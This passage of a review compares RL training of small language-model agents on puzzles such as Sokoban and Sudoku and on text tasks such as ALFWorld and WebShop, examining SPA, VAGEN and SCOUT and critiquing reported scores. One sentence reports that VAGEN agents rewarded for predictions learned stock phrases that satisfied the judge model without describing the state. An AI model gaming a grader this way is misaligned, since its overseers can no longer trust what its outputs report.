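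To explain R1's pattern, Yu and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how accurately each agent's reasoning described the states that its planned actions would lead to. R1 scored 0.93 on Sokoban and 0.36 on ALFWorld. They conclude that R1 can simulate Sokoban in its reasoning but not a household. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because a Sokoban grid shows everything a move can change, whereas opening a drawer in ALFWorld reveals things the agent had no way to know. Part of the low score is therefore unavoidable.

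Small untrained models can also fail almost completely at text tasks. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on Sokoban, WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text environment where the agent carries out science experiments. They measured Pass@1 and Pass@128.

| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B, Pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B, Pass@128 | Llama 3.1-8B, Pass@1 | Llama 3.1-8B, Pass@128 |
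|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 26.07% | 78.57% | 29.82% | 74.29% |
| ScienceWorld | 7.00% | 47.33% | 7.17% | 48.67% |
| Sokoban | 6.90% | 43.80% | 17.70% | 61.40% |
| WebShop | 0.05% | 5.20% | 0.00% | 1.80% |

WebShop, written in ordinary English about everyday products, was the hardest of the four tasks for both models. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in about 1 in 2,000 attempts at WebShop and about 1 in 14 at Sokoban. It scored nearly the same on ScienceWorld as on Sokoban.

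If Qwen2.5-7B had the same 6.9% chance of solving every Sokoban board on each attempt, it would solve practically all of them within 128 attempts. Its actual Pass@128 is 43.8%, so it can solve some boards fairly often and others hardly ever. On WebShop, an equal 0.05% chance on every request would give a Pass@128 of 6.2%, close to the actual 5.2%, so the rare successes there look like luck spread over many requests.

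### After training

Four of these groups went on to train models on puzzles and text tasks in the same study. They trained a separate agent for each environment, so the scores below don't measure transfer between environments. Each score is the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt, on the same kind of task the agent was trained on. A WebShop task counts as solved only if the purchase matches the request.

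| Study | Model | Training | Puzzles | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, then RL | Sokoban 82.5 | ALFWorld 92.5 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | SFT, then RL | Sokoban 88.9 | ALFWorld 92.7, WebShop 77.7 |
| Ge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | Sokoban 58.2 | ALFWorld 69.5, WebShop 67.5, ScienceWorld 27.2 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | RL | Sokoban 26.2, slippery FrozenLake 16.6 | WebShop 22.7 |

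Within each study, agents' scores on the puzzles and the text tasks are of similar magnitude. Scores differ more between studies than between most tasks. The Ge group's lowest score is on a text task, ScienceWorld.

For Ge and colleagues' agents, too, scores before training were a poor guide to scores after it. With training, WebShop rose from 0.05% to 67.5% and Sokoban from 6.9% to 58.2%. When they kept training with the same algorithm for twice as many steps, WebShop reached 71.2% and Sokoban 70.7%, so the gap almost vanished.

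Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *ARLArena*, training Qwen3-4B with ten RL algorithms on all three environments. Before the RL training, they fine-tuned the model on the best games played by Qwen3 models. The ten final scores ranged from 26% to 89% on Sokoban, from 25% to 93% on ALFWorld and from 46% to 78% on WebShop. (The table gives their best algorithm's WebShop score as 77.7%, but its caption gives 74.1%.) Seven of the ten algorithms scored higher on Sokoban than on ALFWorld, and eight scored higher on Sokoban than on WebShop, so which task appears harder depends partly on the algorithm.

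They also tested large models that had not been trained on ALFWorld. GPT-5.2 solved 51.6% of the tasks, against 92.7% for their trained model with four billion parameters. A small model trained in an environment can beat a much larger one that wasn't, both in households described in English and in grids of symbols. Papers on the puzzles often present language agents as already good at text tasks, which is true of agents trained on ALFWorld or WebShop but less true of untrained agents, even large ones.

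He and colleagues report the lowest scores on both the puzzles and the text tasks. Their models are also the smallest, and they trained them by reward alone, without example games. In one Sokoban run, the words of the action made up only 4% of what the model wrote, and the rest was reasoning, but standard training gives every word equal weight. They therefore gave the reasoning a tenth of its usual weight and some action words extra weight. Scores rose from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban, from 16.6% to 27.0% on slippery FrozenLake and from 22.7% to 36.7% on WebShop. The gains are similar in size, which suggests that the problem with equal weighting has little to do with whether the state is a grid or a web page.

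### Reading scores side by side

Some of a weak agent's puzzle score comes from chance, but almost none of its WebShop score does. Random play solves some Sokoban boards, such as the one above that needs only two moves. It almost never finds the right product among more than a million in WebShop, or finds, cleans and puts away a mug in ALFWorld with 20 actions to choose from at every turn. An agent that scores 60% on both Sokoban and ALFWorld is therefore not necessarily equally good at both.

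Step limits matter as well. Wang, Ma and colleagues and He and colleagues both used RAGEN's code to train Qwen2.5 models with the PPO algorithm for 200 rounds. They got very different results:

| Model and puzzle | Wang, Ma and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, slippery FrozenLake | 74% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one-box Sokoban | 37% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4×4 Sudoku | 18% | 81% |

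He and colleagues allowed ten moves on FrozenLake and Sokoban instead of 25. This is probably the main reason for the difference in the first row, since a move on the ice goes the intended way only a third of the time. The move limit can't explain the difference in the Sudoku row, where He and colleagues got the much higher score with 16 moves instead of 25. Their puzzles may have been easier, or one of the training runs may have been unlucky. Results do vary between runs. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' own Sudoku experiments, the same training took the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 18%, the 3-billion one to 6%, and the 7-billion one to 74%.

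Scores before training vary in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% of Wang, Ma and colleagues' one-box Sokoban boards, 26% of Yu and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles and 7% of Ge and colleagues'. A gap of 10 or 20 points between a puzzle and a text task is hard to interpret when scores on versions of the same puzzle differ by nearly 30 points.

How a study counts success can matter even more. In He and colleagues' study, a 3-billion-parameter agent bought something in 96.9% of its WebShop episodes but bought the right thing in 22.7%. The same kind of agent solved 26.2% of its Sokoban boards, so it was far better at shopping than at Sokoban by the first measure and slightly worse by the second. In ARLArena, the agent trained with the standard GRPO algorithm earned 75.3% of the available WebShop reward, which gives partial credit, and fully satisfied 57.7% of requests. Both figures are below its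 83.9% on Sokoban, so the choice of measure changes only the size of the gap. Sokoban offers less choice of measure because a board is either solved or not.

Some studies test agents on few puzzles. He et al. tested each puzzle agent on 32 boards, with 16 attempts at each. If an agent tends to solve a given board either every time or never, those 512 games give little more information than 32 would. The standard error of a score of 26% could then be as large as 8 percentage points. For WebShop, they used 256 different requests.

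A safer comparison changes one thing and keeps the environments, limits and scoring fixed. Yu and colleagues' table allows this for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained R1 to reason at length. V3 solved similar shares of the Sokoban boards (57.0%) and the ALFWorld household tasks (55.2%). R1 solved 96.6% and 62.5%, while writing nearly six times as much text per turn. Longer reasoning therefore added about 40 points on Sokoban and 7 on ALFWorld. It helps most when the agent can see the whole problem and work out its moves in advance. It helps less in ALFWorld because the agent has to search for objects, for example by opening drawers.

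## Why does training by reward stall on the puzzles?

Chen and colleagues trained small models with plain reinforcement learning and tracked Pass@1, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, and Pass@8, the chance of solving it in at least one of eight. On Sokoban, 1,000 training steps raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's Pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its Pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. The same happened on FrozenLake, where Pass@1 rose from 17.2% to 22.1% and Pass@8 fell from 49.2% to 30.7%. On ALFWorld and WebShop both measures rose, and Pass@8 soon came close to 100%.

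They call the fall in Pass@8 exploration collapse. They argue that the agent settles on the few ways of acting that happen to work because it doesn't understand the puzzle's states or how its moves change them.

### How far the collapse goes

The trained agent has a Pass@1 of 25.6% and a Pass@8 of 34.0%. If all boards were equally hard, its Pass@8 would be about 91%, so it solves some boards nearly every time and the rest almost never. If both figures come from the same attempts, dividing Pass@1 by Pass@8 gives the agent's success rate on the boards it can solve at all. That rate rose from about a third before training to about three quarters after it.

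The collapse is less regular than it appears from the Qwen2.5-1.5B figures. This table shows Pass@8 (in percent) before and after plain RL for all four models that Chen and colleagues trained.

| Model | Sokoban, before | Sokoban, after | FrozenLake, before | FrozenLake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.8 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 34.0 | 49.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
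| LLaMA3.2-1B | 33.2 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 24.6 |

On Sokoban, Pass@8 fell clearly for one model, stayed level for another and rose for two. On FrozenLake it fell for all four, though the smallest model's drop is within the margin of error. The percentages fit a test of 256 boards, which would give each one a standard error of about 3 points. Sudoku doesn't show the pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 1.6% and 11.3% on the two measures to zero on both, and the other three models started at zero and barely moved.

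The collapse also comes late in training. On Sokoban, Pass@k rose for the first 400 steps, even with 1,024 attempts per board, then declined over the remaining 600.

### SPA, step by step

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called SPA (Self-Experience Agent), which teaches the model to describe the current state and predict the next one before RL begins.

**Adding coordinates.** The environment appends the sentence of coordinates to each board, with rows and columns counted from zero. Chen and colleagues call this state estimation, though a program does the estimating:

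```
######
#__P_#
#_XO_#
###__#
######
######
Player (P) is at (1,3); box (X) is at (2,2); target (O) is at (2,3).
```

The untrained model plays the game. On every turn, it is prompted to copy out the current state, plan, predict the state after its moves, and then give the moves. Suppose on this board it plans Down, Left and predicts that the box will land on the target.

Those two moves actually push the box the wrong way, to (2,1). A program corrects the record by replacing the model's description and prediction with the true states from the simulator. It leaves the plan and the moves unchanged, so the record now pairs a bad plan with its real result.

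**Fine-tuning on the records.** The model trains on 1,280 samples of its own play, passing over them five times in the best version. With τ₁ … τ_T as the tokens of a record, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1 / Σᵢ Mᵢ) · Σᵢ Mᵢ · ln p_θ(τᵢ | τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that the model gives each token, and Mᵢ is 1 for tokens in the model's reply and 0 for tokens from the environment. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives the tokens in the corrected reply, which is the logarithm of the reply's perplexity. The corrected states are part of the reply, so the model has to learn them.

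PPO then trains the fine-tuned model for 1,000 steps on the task reward alone, with the coordinates still in the prompt. The agent doesn't use its predictions to search through possible moves. Chen and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as a starting point for RL and don't claim that it produces a working simulator.

The fine-tuning makes the agent worse at first, probably because the agent also learns to repeat its own bad moves. On Sokoban, when the model is given coordinates, fine-tuning lowers the share of boards it solves in one attempt from 15.7% to 8.3%, and its Pass@8 from 43.8% to 36.7%. The benefit appears only after RL. Each cell in the table below gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's Pass@1 and then Pass@8, in percent.

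| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Plain RL | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL with coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

SPA had the highest Pass@1 of any training method for all four models on all three puzzles. According to the paper, SPA lets models of under three billion parameters surpass GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that Chen and colleagues did not train. This holds for some Pass@1 results. Qwen2.5-1.5B with SPA beats GPT-OSS-20B on Sokoban (59.8% against 45.8%) and narrowly on FrozenLake (70.9% against 68.8%). But GPT-OSS-20B's Pass@8 is 84.4% on Sokoban and 100% on FrozenLake, so the trained small model still solves fewer boards when each model gets eight attempts.

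### Which parts of SPA do the work

Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, mostly with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sokoban. Every variant in this table ends with the same RL training.

| Variant | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| Coordinates, no fine-tuning | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning, no coordinates | 36.3 | 40.6 |
| SPA with the model's uncorrected states | 39.2 | 44.2 |
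| SPA with random moves as data | 20.2 | 50.0 |
| SPA with one pass over the data | 29.2 | 52.7 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 |

Coordinates alone account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA adds to Pass@1 on Sokoban. The coordinates must be correct. When Chen and colleagues kept the sentence but filled it with random positions, both measures stayed low throughout training. So the model uses the content of the sentence, and the more familiar style of the text isn't enough.

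A larger drop in perplexity also does not mean a larger gain in Pass@1. Coordinates lower perplexity much more on FrozenLake than on Sudoku, yet they raised Pass@1 after RL by only 5.5 points on FrozenLake and by 39 points on Sudoku. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, coordinates lowered the score from 31.4% to 26.2%.

Coordinates also don't make the agent's attempts more varied. With them, Pass@1 is 52.7% and Pass@8 is 53.9%, so seven more attempts at each board add only 1.2 points. The agent solves more boards than the plain RL agent, but its attempts vary even less. If exploration collapse means a loss of variety, coordinates didn't fix it on Sokoban. They raised Pass@8 by making the agent better at the game.

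The fine-tuning is more important on FrozenLake, where it accounts for 43 of SPA's 49 points. Three ablations on Sokoban indicate what the model learns from it:

- When the model trained on its own descriptions and predictions without correction, it did worse than with coordinates and no fine-tuning at all (39.2% against 52.7%). Practice in the format is therefore not what helps, and wrong states do harm.
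- When Chen and colleagues blanked out the described and predicted states and left them out of the loss, fine-tuning brought no improvement in RL. This is the best evidence that the gain comes from learning states and their changes, because the model still went through a round of fine-tuning on its own games.
- When the moves in the data came from a random generator, Pass@1 fell to 20.2%, although the recorded outcomes were still true.

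After one pass over records of random moves, followed by RL, the model solved 0.1% of boards. The world-model explanation alone does not easily account for this result, since the rules of Sokoban are the same whoever makes the moves. A random player rarely pushes a box, so its records may contain little of what the model needs to learn. But the records also replaced the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence, "I will push the box to the target," which the model may have learned to write instead of a plan.

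Another test, run without coordinates, compares kinds of reasoning. An agent fine-tuned to write a prediction but no plan reached 28.9%, and one that wrote both reached 36.3%. Chen and colleagues compare these with 25.6% for an agent that writes a plan but no prediction, and conclude that prediction adds something that planning does not. But the plan-only agent was trained with plain RL and had no fine-tuning stage, so the comparison changes both the kind of reasoning and the training.

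### Is the missing piece a world model?

The ablations support a modest version of the explanation, that true information about states, in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data, makes RL work much better on these puzzles, and false information doesn't. Whether the agent ends up with a world model is less clear. Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent correctly predicted the next state during SPA's Sokoban run. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% after fine-tuning to 44.4% by step 100, then stayed about level, averaging 46.6% over steps 301 to 500, while the success rate kept climbing. By the end, the agent solved 59.8% of boards in one attempt but still got more than half its predictions wrong. A prediction may cover several moves, which makes it harder, but much of the late improvement in success must have come from something other than better prediction.

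The claim that SPA restores exploration also needs qualifying. Its agents visit fewer distinct states than plain RL agents, 25 against 40 on Sokoban and 23 against 32 on FrozenLake. However, the share of visited states that lie on at least one successful path rises from 12.5% to 48.0% on Sokoban and from 28.1% to 78.3% on FrozenLake. Chen and colleagues describe this as more useful exploration, but the share would rise in any agent that wins more often, because each win adds states to successful paths. Their other measure, how much the agent's sequences of moves differ between attempts, also rose and is better evidence of variety.

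SPA needs the true state from the simulator to write the coordinates and to correct the records. That state is easy to get for a small grid, but on a website or in a robot's kitchen there may be no record of it. The result with uncorrected states suggests that a poor substitute would be worse than skipping the fine-tuning.

The numbers come from single runs of models with at most three billion parameters, and runs with RAGEN's code vary a great deal, as the Sudoku scores of Wang, Ma and colleagues showed. When Chen and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO as a check, plain RL scored zero on both Sokoban and FrozenLake, below the untrained model. SPA reached 74.1% on FrozenLake, but on Sokoban it beat coordinates alone by only 1.7 points, 42.2% to 40.5%. The large effects, such as SPA's on FrozenLake, appear with both algorithms and can probably be trusted, but differences of a few points can't.

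### Rewarding predictions during RL

SPA keeps the teaching of states separate from RL. The opposite design rewards correct descriptions and predictions during RL itself, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *VAGEN*. Their agents are vision-language models that see each state as an image. On every turn the agent writes what it sees and what it expects to see next. A second language model, acting as judge, helps to compare both with the true state, and the agent earns

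r = 0.5 × (match with the current state) + 0.5 × (match with the next state)

on top of the reward for the task. In the VAGEN team's own tests with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, requiring the agent to write descriptions and predictions, without rewarding their accuracy, gave success rates of 0.61 on Sokoban and 0.71 on FrozenLake. Free-form reasoning gave 0.57 and 0.68. Rewarding accuracy, together with a new method of assigning credit to individual turns, raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.74. Most of the gain on Sokoban therefore comes from the reward and the credit method combined.

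VAGEN also compared ways of writing the state. On Sokoban, plain sentences gave 0.61, the grid of symbols 0.49 and a list of exact coordinates 0.28. Coordinates had greatly helped Chen and colleagues' agents, probably because the environment supplied them, whereas VAGEN's agents had to read them off a picture.

Chen and colleagues reimplemented VAGEN for their text puzzles, using the same coordinates as SPA. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, VAGEN reached 44.5% on Sokoban, 37.7% on FrozenLake and 0.0% on Sudoku, compared with SPA's 59.8%, 70.9% and 59.6%. They tentatively suggest that VAGEN's extra reward interferes with the task reward. They also warn that their reimplementation may not show VAGEN at its best.

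Their scores for all four models don't show interference on every puzzle. The VAGEN version beat RL on coordinates alone in seven of the eight tests on Sokoban and FrozenLake. On Sudoku, it scored 0.1% or less with every model, while RL on coordinates alone scored between 4.5% and 45.0%. The cause of the Sudoku failure seems as likely to be a poorly tuned reward as a conflict inherent in the method.

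VAGEN found that when agents were rewarded for their predictions, some learned stock phrases that satisfied the judge without describing the particular state. The agents' replies also became shorter and more uniform during training, with or without the prediction reward, so teaching an agent to predict does not by itself stop RL from narrowing what it writes.

Work outside the puzzles gives little sign that training an agent to predict must conflict with training it by reward. *ECHO* (2026) trains terminal agents to predict the terminal's output during RL, using an ordinary prediction loss rather than a reward for the predictions. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tried such a loss before RL, during RL and at both stages. For Qwen3 4B, using it at both stages gave the best Pass@16 on a set of terminal tasks, 20.2% against 18.0% without prediction training.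 For the 8B model, using it only before RL was best, at 27.0% against 23.6%. Neither gain is large relative to the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 points.

### Does the collapse depend on unfamiliar states?

Chen and colleagues tie the collapse to environments whose text the model finds improbable. Later results on FrozenLake point to the conditions of training instead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models on FrozenLake with firm ice and up to 70 turns. Pass@8 rose in every case:

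| Model | Before RL | After GRPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 78.0 | 85.0 |

This experiment differs from Chen and colleagues' because the models are newer and larger, and firm ice is easier to learn. The turn limit also differs, and that probably matters. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the turns, the GRPO agents did slightly worse than the untrained models (28.7% against 30.3% for the smaller model), but the PPO agents still did better.

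Their analysis of single moves suggests why. From the same position, the GRPO-trained agent chose a better move than the untrained model in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it did so in 65.7%. RL had mainly taught it to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. If Chen and colleagues kept to RAGEN's standard limit of ten moves, their agents had little room to recover.

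RL can narrow behaviour in text tasks too. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, show one RL-trained agent in ALFWorld repeating an impossible action until its steps run out, and another walking back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. They reduced both invalid and repeated actions by subtracting a small amount of reward whenever an action returned an observation the agent had already seen in that episode. ALFWorld's text is the most predictable in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so unfamiliar text can't explain these loops.

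The term "exploration collapse" also has a use that involves no training. *APEX* (2026) applies it to an agent that runs on Gemini 3 Flash and keeps notes on its past games. In a 5×5 maze, the agent found a route to a reward of 40 and repeated it episode after episode. It never found the cell worth 80, which a version without notes sometimes reached.

### Other explanations for the stall

Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-2*, attribute the stall to rewards that vary too little. GRPO scores each attempt at a board relative to the others, so if all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing about the game from that board. The training loss also contains terms unrelated to the task, such as one that keeps the model close to its starting point, and these still affect every reply. When most boards give no useful scores, these terms dominate, and the agent drifts towards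 reasoning that would fit any board equally well. Wang, Gui and colleagues detect this drift by checking whether a piece of reasoning is more likely given its own board than given the others. This link between reasoning and board weakens before the success rate falls.

One remedy is to update the model only on the boards where the attempts' rewards differ most. With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, without coordinates or practice in prediction. So part of the stall comes from the training signal, and fixing that part doesn't require a better understanding of the puzzle. But with GRPO, the FrozenLake score fell by 3 points, and the advantage disappeared on the most slippery ice, where rewards differ mainly by luck.

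This account doesn't explain why coordinates help. Before RL, adding coordinates barely changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on Sokoban and lowered it on Sudoku from 1.6% to 0.3%, so the early rewards can't have varied more. Yet RL with coordinates then raised Sudoku success to 39.1%. Wang, Ma and colleagues offer another rival explanation, that trial and error is inefficient in long text.

The training objective may also matter. Standard RL rewards each attempt separately, which favours repeating whatever works most often. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, on mazes, a model rewarded for a group of attempts together kept giving varied answers when it was unsure, whereas training on single attempts made its answers converge.

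Chen and colleagues point out that a gap between Pass@1 and Pass@k is not new. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL on maths problems answered in one turn raises the success of single attempts, but that the untrained model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. Agents that gather information seem to behave differently. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that need two linked searches. The untrained model solved 77 at least once, the RL-trained model 81, and a model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training problems 73. The differences are only a few questions, but they suggest that imitation can also narrow the range of problems an agent can solve. SPA's records come from the model's own play, which may be why its fine-tuning does not have a lasting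 narrowing effect.

SPA also helps where there is no collapse to fix. On ALFWorld it raised the Pass@1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL from 30.4% to 52.1% and its Pass@8 from 76.5% to 93.3%. This result comes from one run of one small model, but the 22-point gain in Pass@1 is similar to the same model's gains of 18 to 24 points on the three puzzles. Learning to predict what actions do seems to help agents in general, not only on puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols.

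## Is the obstacle understanding the puzzle or the cost of trial and error?

Chen and colleagues argue that small agents stall because they don't understand the puzzles' states and moves. Wang, Ma and colleagues agree that the puzzles are unfamiliar to the models, but they argue that the main bottleneck is exploration. They think a language model could learn the puzzles by trial and error, but each trial takes too many resources for it to run enough of them.

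### Why trials are expensive

A language model uses all of its parameters to generate each token. If a model with three billion parameters writes 100 tokens before each move, one move takes about 3 × 10¹¹ multiplications. A network with 10,000 parameters that outputs a move directly needs about 10,000 multiplications, thirty million times fewer.

Conventional networks also need many games. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early attempt to teach networks Sokoban on a 10×10 grid, equates one billion frames of training with just under 20 million games. RAGEN's standard set-up gives a language model 128 games per round, or 25,600 in 200 rounds. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that 200 rounds on Rubik's Cube took 24 GPU-hours, so 20 million games at that rate would take nearly 19,000 GPU-hours. Sokoban and Rubik's Cube differ, but the order of magnitude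 supports their point about how much compute trial and error requires.

They add that a language model searches a vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens to choose among, say, four directions. This part of the argument is weaker, because the model does not pick tokens at random and the prompt already steers it to the names of legal moves. The waste more plausibly arises because two replies can differ in every sentence of their reasoning and still end in "Right", so much of the variety in the text has no effect on the move.

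The cost of generating each token also can't explain why models do worse on the puzzles than on text tasks, since it is the same in WebShop. Ge and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B almost never succeeded at WebShop before training, but reached a 67.5% success rate after RL. For the cost argument to hold, the model must also learn less from early failures at the puzzles than from early failures in WebShop. That may be partly because WebShop gives partial credit for near misses.

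### SCOUT, step by step

Wang, Ma and colleagues' method, SCOUT (Sub-Scale Collaboration On Unseen Tasks), hands the trial and error to small conventional networks, which they call scouts.

To explore, a scout plays the original game without any text. It receives the board as a vector of zeros and ones and outputs one number for each possible move. For each puzzle, the researchers train one scout with DQN and another with PPO, and keep the better one.

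DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns a value Q(s, a), the total reward still to come if the player makes move a in state s and plays well afterwards. A factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Training minimises the average of

( r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it led to, and the maximum is over the next moves a′. Q⁻ is an older, frozen copy of the network, which stops the target from shifting with every update. The algorithm stores past moves and trains on random samples of them, so it can use each move many times.

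Suppose solving a cube earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The winning turn on a cube one turn from solved then has a value of 1. Once the network has learned this, the right turn on a cube two turns away gets 0.9, and on a cube three turns away 0.81. The values spread backwards from the solved cube, and the scout plays the move with the highest value.

PPO works for a scout much as it does for a language model. It adjusts the probabilities of moves directly, using A, the amount by which a move turned out better than the critic expected. With ρ as the move's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the average of

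min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and a move with probability 0.25 turned out well, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.30 and nothing beyond. One lucky game therefore can't change the scout's play too much.

Wang, Ma and colleagues put the size of a scout at about 10,000 parameters, which fits their simpler networks. The PPO scout for the cube, for example, has about 14,000 weights for choosing moves if it gets one input for every combination of sticker and colour. The Sokoban scouts are larger convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches. Their published layer sizes imply about 1.2 million weights for DQN and 5 million for PPO. Qwen2.5-3B is still 600 times larger than the largest scout.

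In the distillation step, the chosen scout plays 4,000 games. A program rewrites them as dialogues, using RAGEN's standard text for the boards and putting the scout's move where the language model's answer would go. The program leaves the reasoning part of each reply empty because scouts have no reasoning to record. The language model then learns to reproduce the replies in three passes over the dialogues. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) also trains a model on a stronger model's actions with an empty reasoning block, but on tasks other than these puzzles.

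In the evolution stage, the fine-tuned model plays the text version of the puzzle and trains with PPO for 200 rounds. It is now prompted to write its reasoning before each move.

### What each stage adds

The table follows Qwen2.5-3B through the stages and compares it with the better scout in each row.

| Setting | Untrained | RL alone | After imitation | After imitation and RL | Better scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
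| FrozenLake, firm ice | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| FrozenLake, slippery ice | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sokoban, one box | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Cube, one turn | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cube, two turns | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cube, three turns | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
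| Sudoku, 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 2048 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bandit | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The three cube settings account for 44% of the gain over RL alone, and FrozenLake for only 5%, because RL alone already does well there. Model size made little difference once the model had a scout's games to copy. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters reached final averages of 0.81, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88, compared with 0.24, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.48 with RL alone.

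On most puzzles, the language model ends up about as good as the scout that taught it. The exception is Sudoku, where it scores 0.29 after imitation and 0.97 after RL, well above the scout's 0.85. Wang, Ma and colleagues say that imitation had taught the model the rules and RL then activated that knowledge. Writing out reasoning may matter as much. After imitation, the model answers without writing anything first, which makes Sudoku hard because each cell requires checking a row, a column and a box. RL requires it to write first, and it starts to name the missing digit before placing it. On FrozenLake and Rubik's Cube, the trained models often just write the intended move as their reasoning and then repeat it as their answer, so they seem to copy the scout, only more slowly.

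The paper's example of Sudoku reasoning is a single correct line. The project's web page, *SCOUT*, gives a longer example, but it ends by placing a 2 in a cell that already contains a 1 in the grid shown, so it is poor evidence of careful deduction.

A model's score after imitation is a poor guide to what it has learned. A one-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved 8% of one-box Sokoban boards untrained and 11% after imitation. RL raised the untrained model's score to 26% and the imitation-trained model's to 95%. On Sokoban in pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.36 after imitation, below the 0.57 it reached with RL alone, but RL after imitation raised its score to 0.95. Imitation must have changed something that the success rate didn't reflect. Possibly, training on empty reasoning spoils the format of the replies and RL soon repairs it.

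After fine-tuning on thousands of puzzle games, Qwen2.5-3B's average on nine language benchmarks rose from 0.56 to 0.60, with no overall sign of damage to its other abilities. Part of that rise comes from trivia questions, whose answers puzzles can't teach, so the model probably just answers in a form that the scoring accepts more often.

### Cost, and a weak teacher

Wang, Ma and colleagues measured computing time on one task, a Rubik's Cube scrambled with three turns. RL alone used 24.0 GPU-hours and scored 0.14. SCOUT scored 0.90 using 9.6 GPU-hours (1.6 for imitation and 8.0 for RL), plus ten minutes of scout training on a CPU.

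Both runs had 200 rounds of RL, so the 60% saving comes from shorter rounds. A failing agent plays all 25 turns and writes reasoning at each one, while an agent that can solve the cube needs about three turns and has learned to write briefly. The saving may not carry over to other puzzles, because in some, such as 2048, better play makes games longer.

To test how good the teacher has to be, they stopped a scout's training after 10% of its run and let Qwen2.5-3B imitate that one:

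| | Cube, three turns | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scout | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Language model after imitating it | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| The same model after RL | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| With a fully trained scout, after RL | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| RL alone | 0.14 | 0.06 |

For Sudoku, the weak teacher was as good as the strong one. The model seems to need only some initial successes for RL to reinforce. That would explain why RL alone worked so much better on Sudoku for the 7-billion-parameter model, the only one of the four Qwen models that scored above 0.00 before training. For the cube, the teacher's quality clearly mattered. The weak teacher's student surpassed its teacher but stayed 30 points below the student of the fully trained scout.

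### What a tiny network's success means

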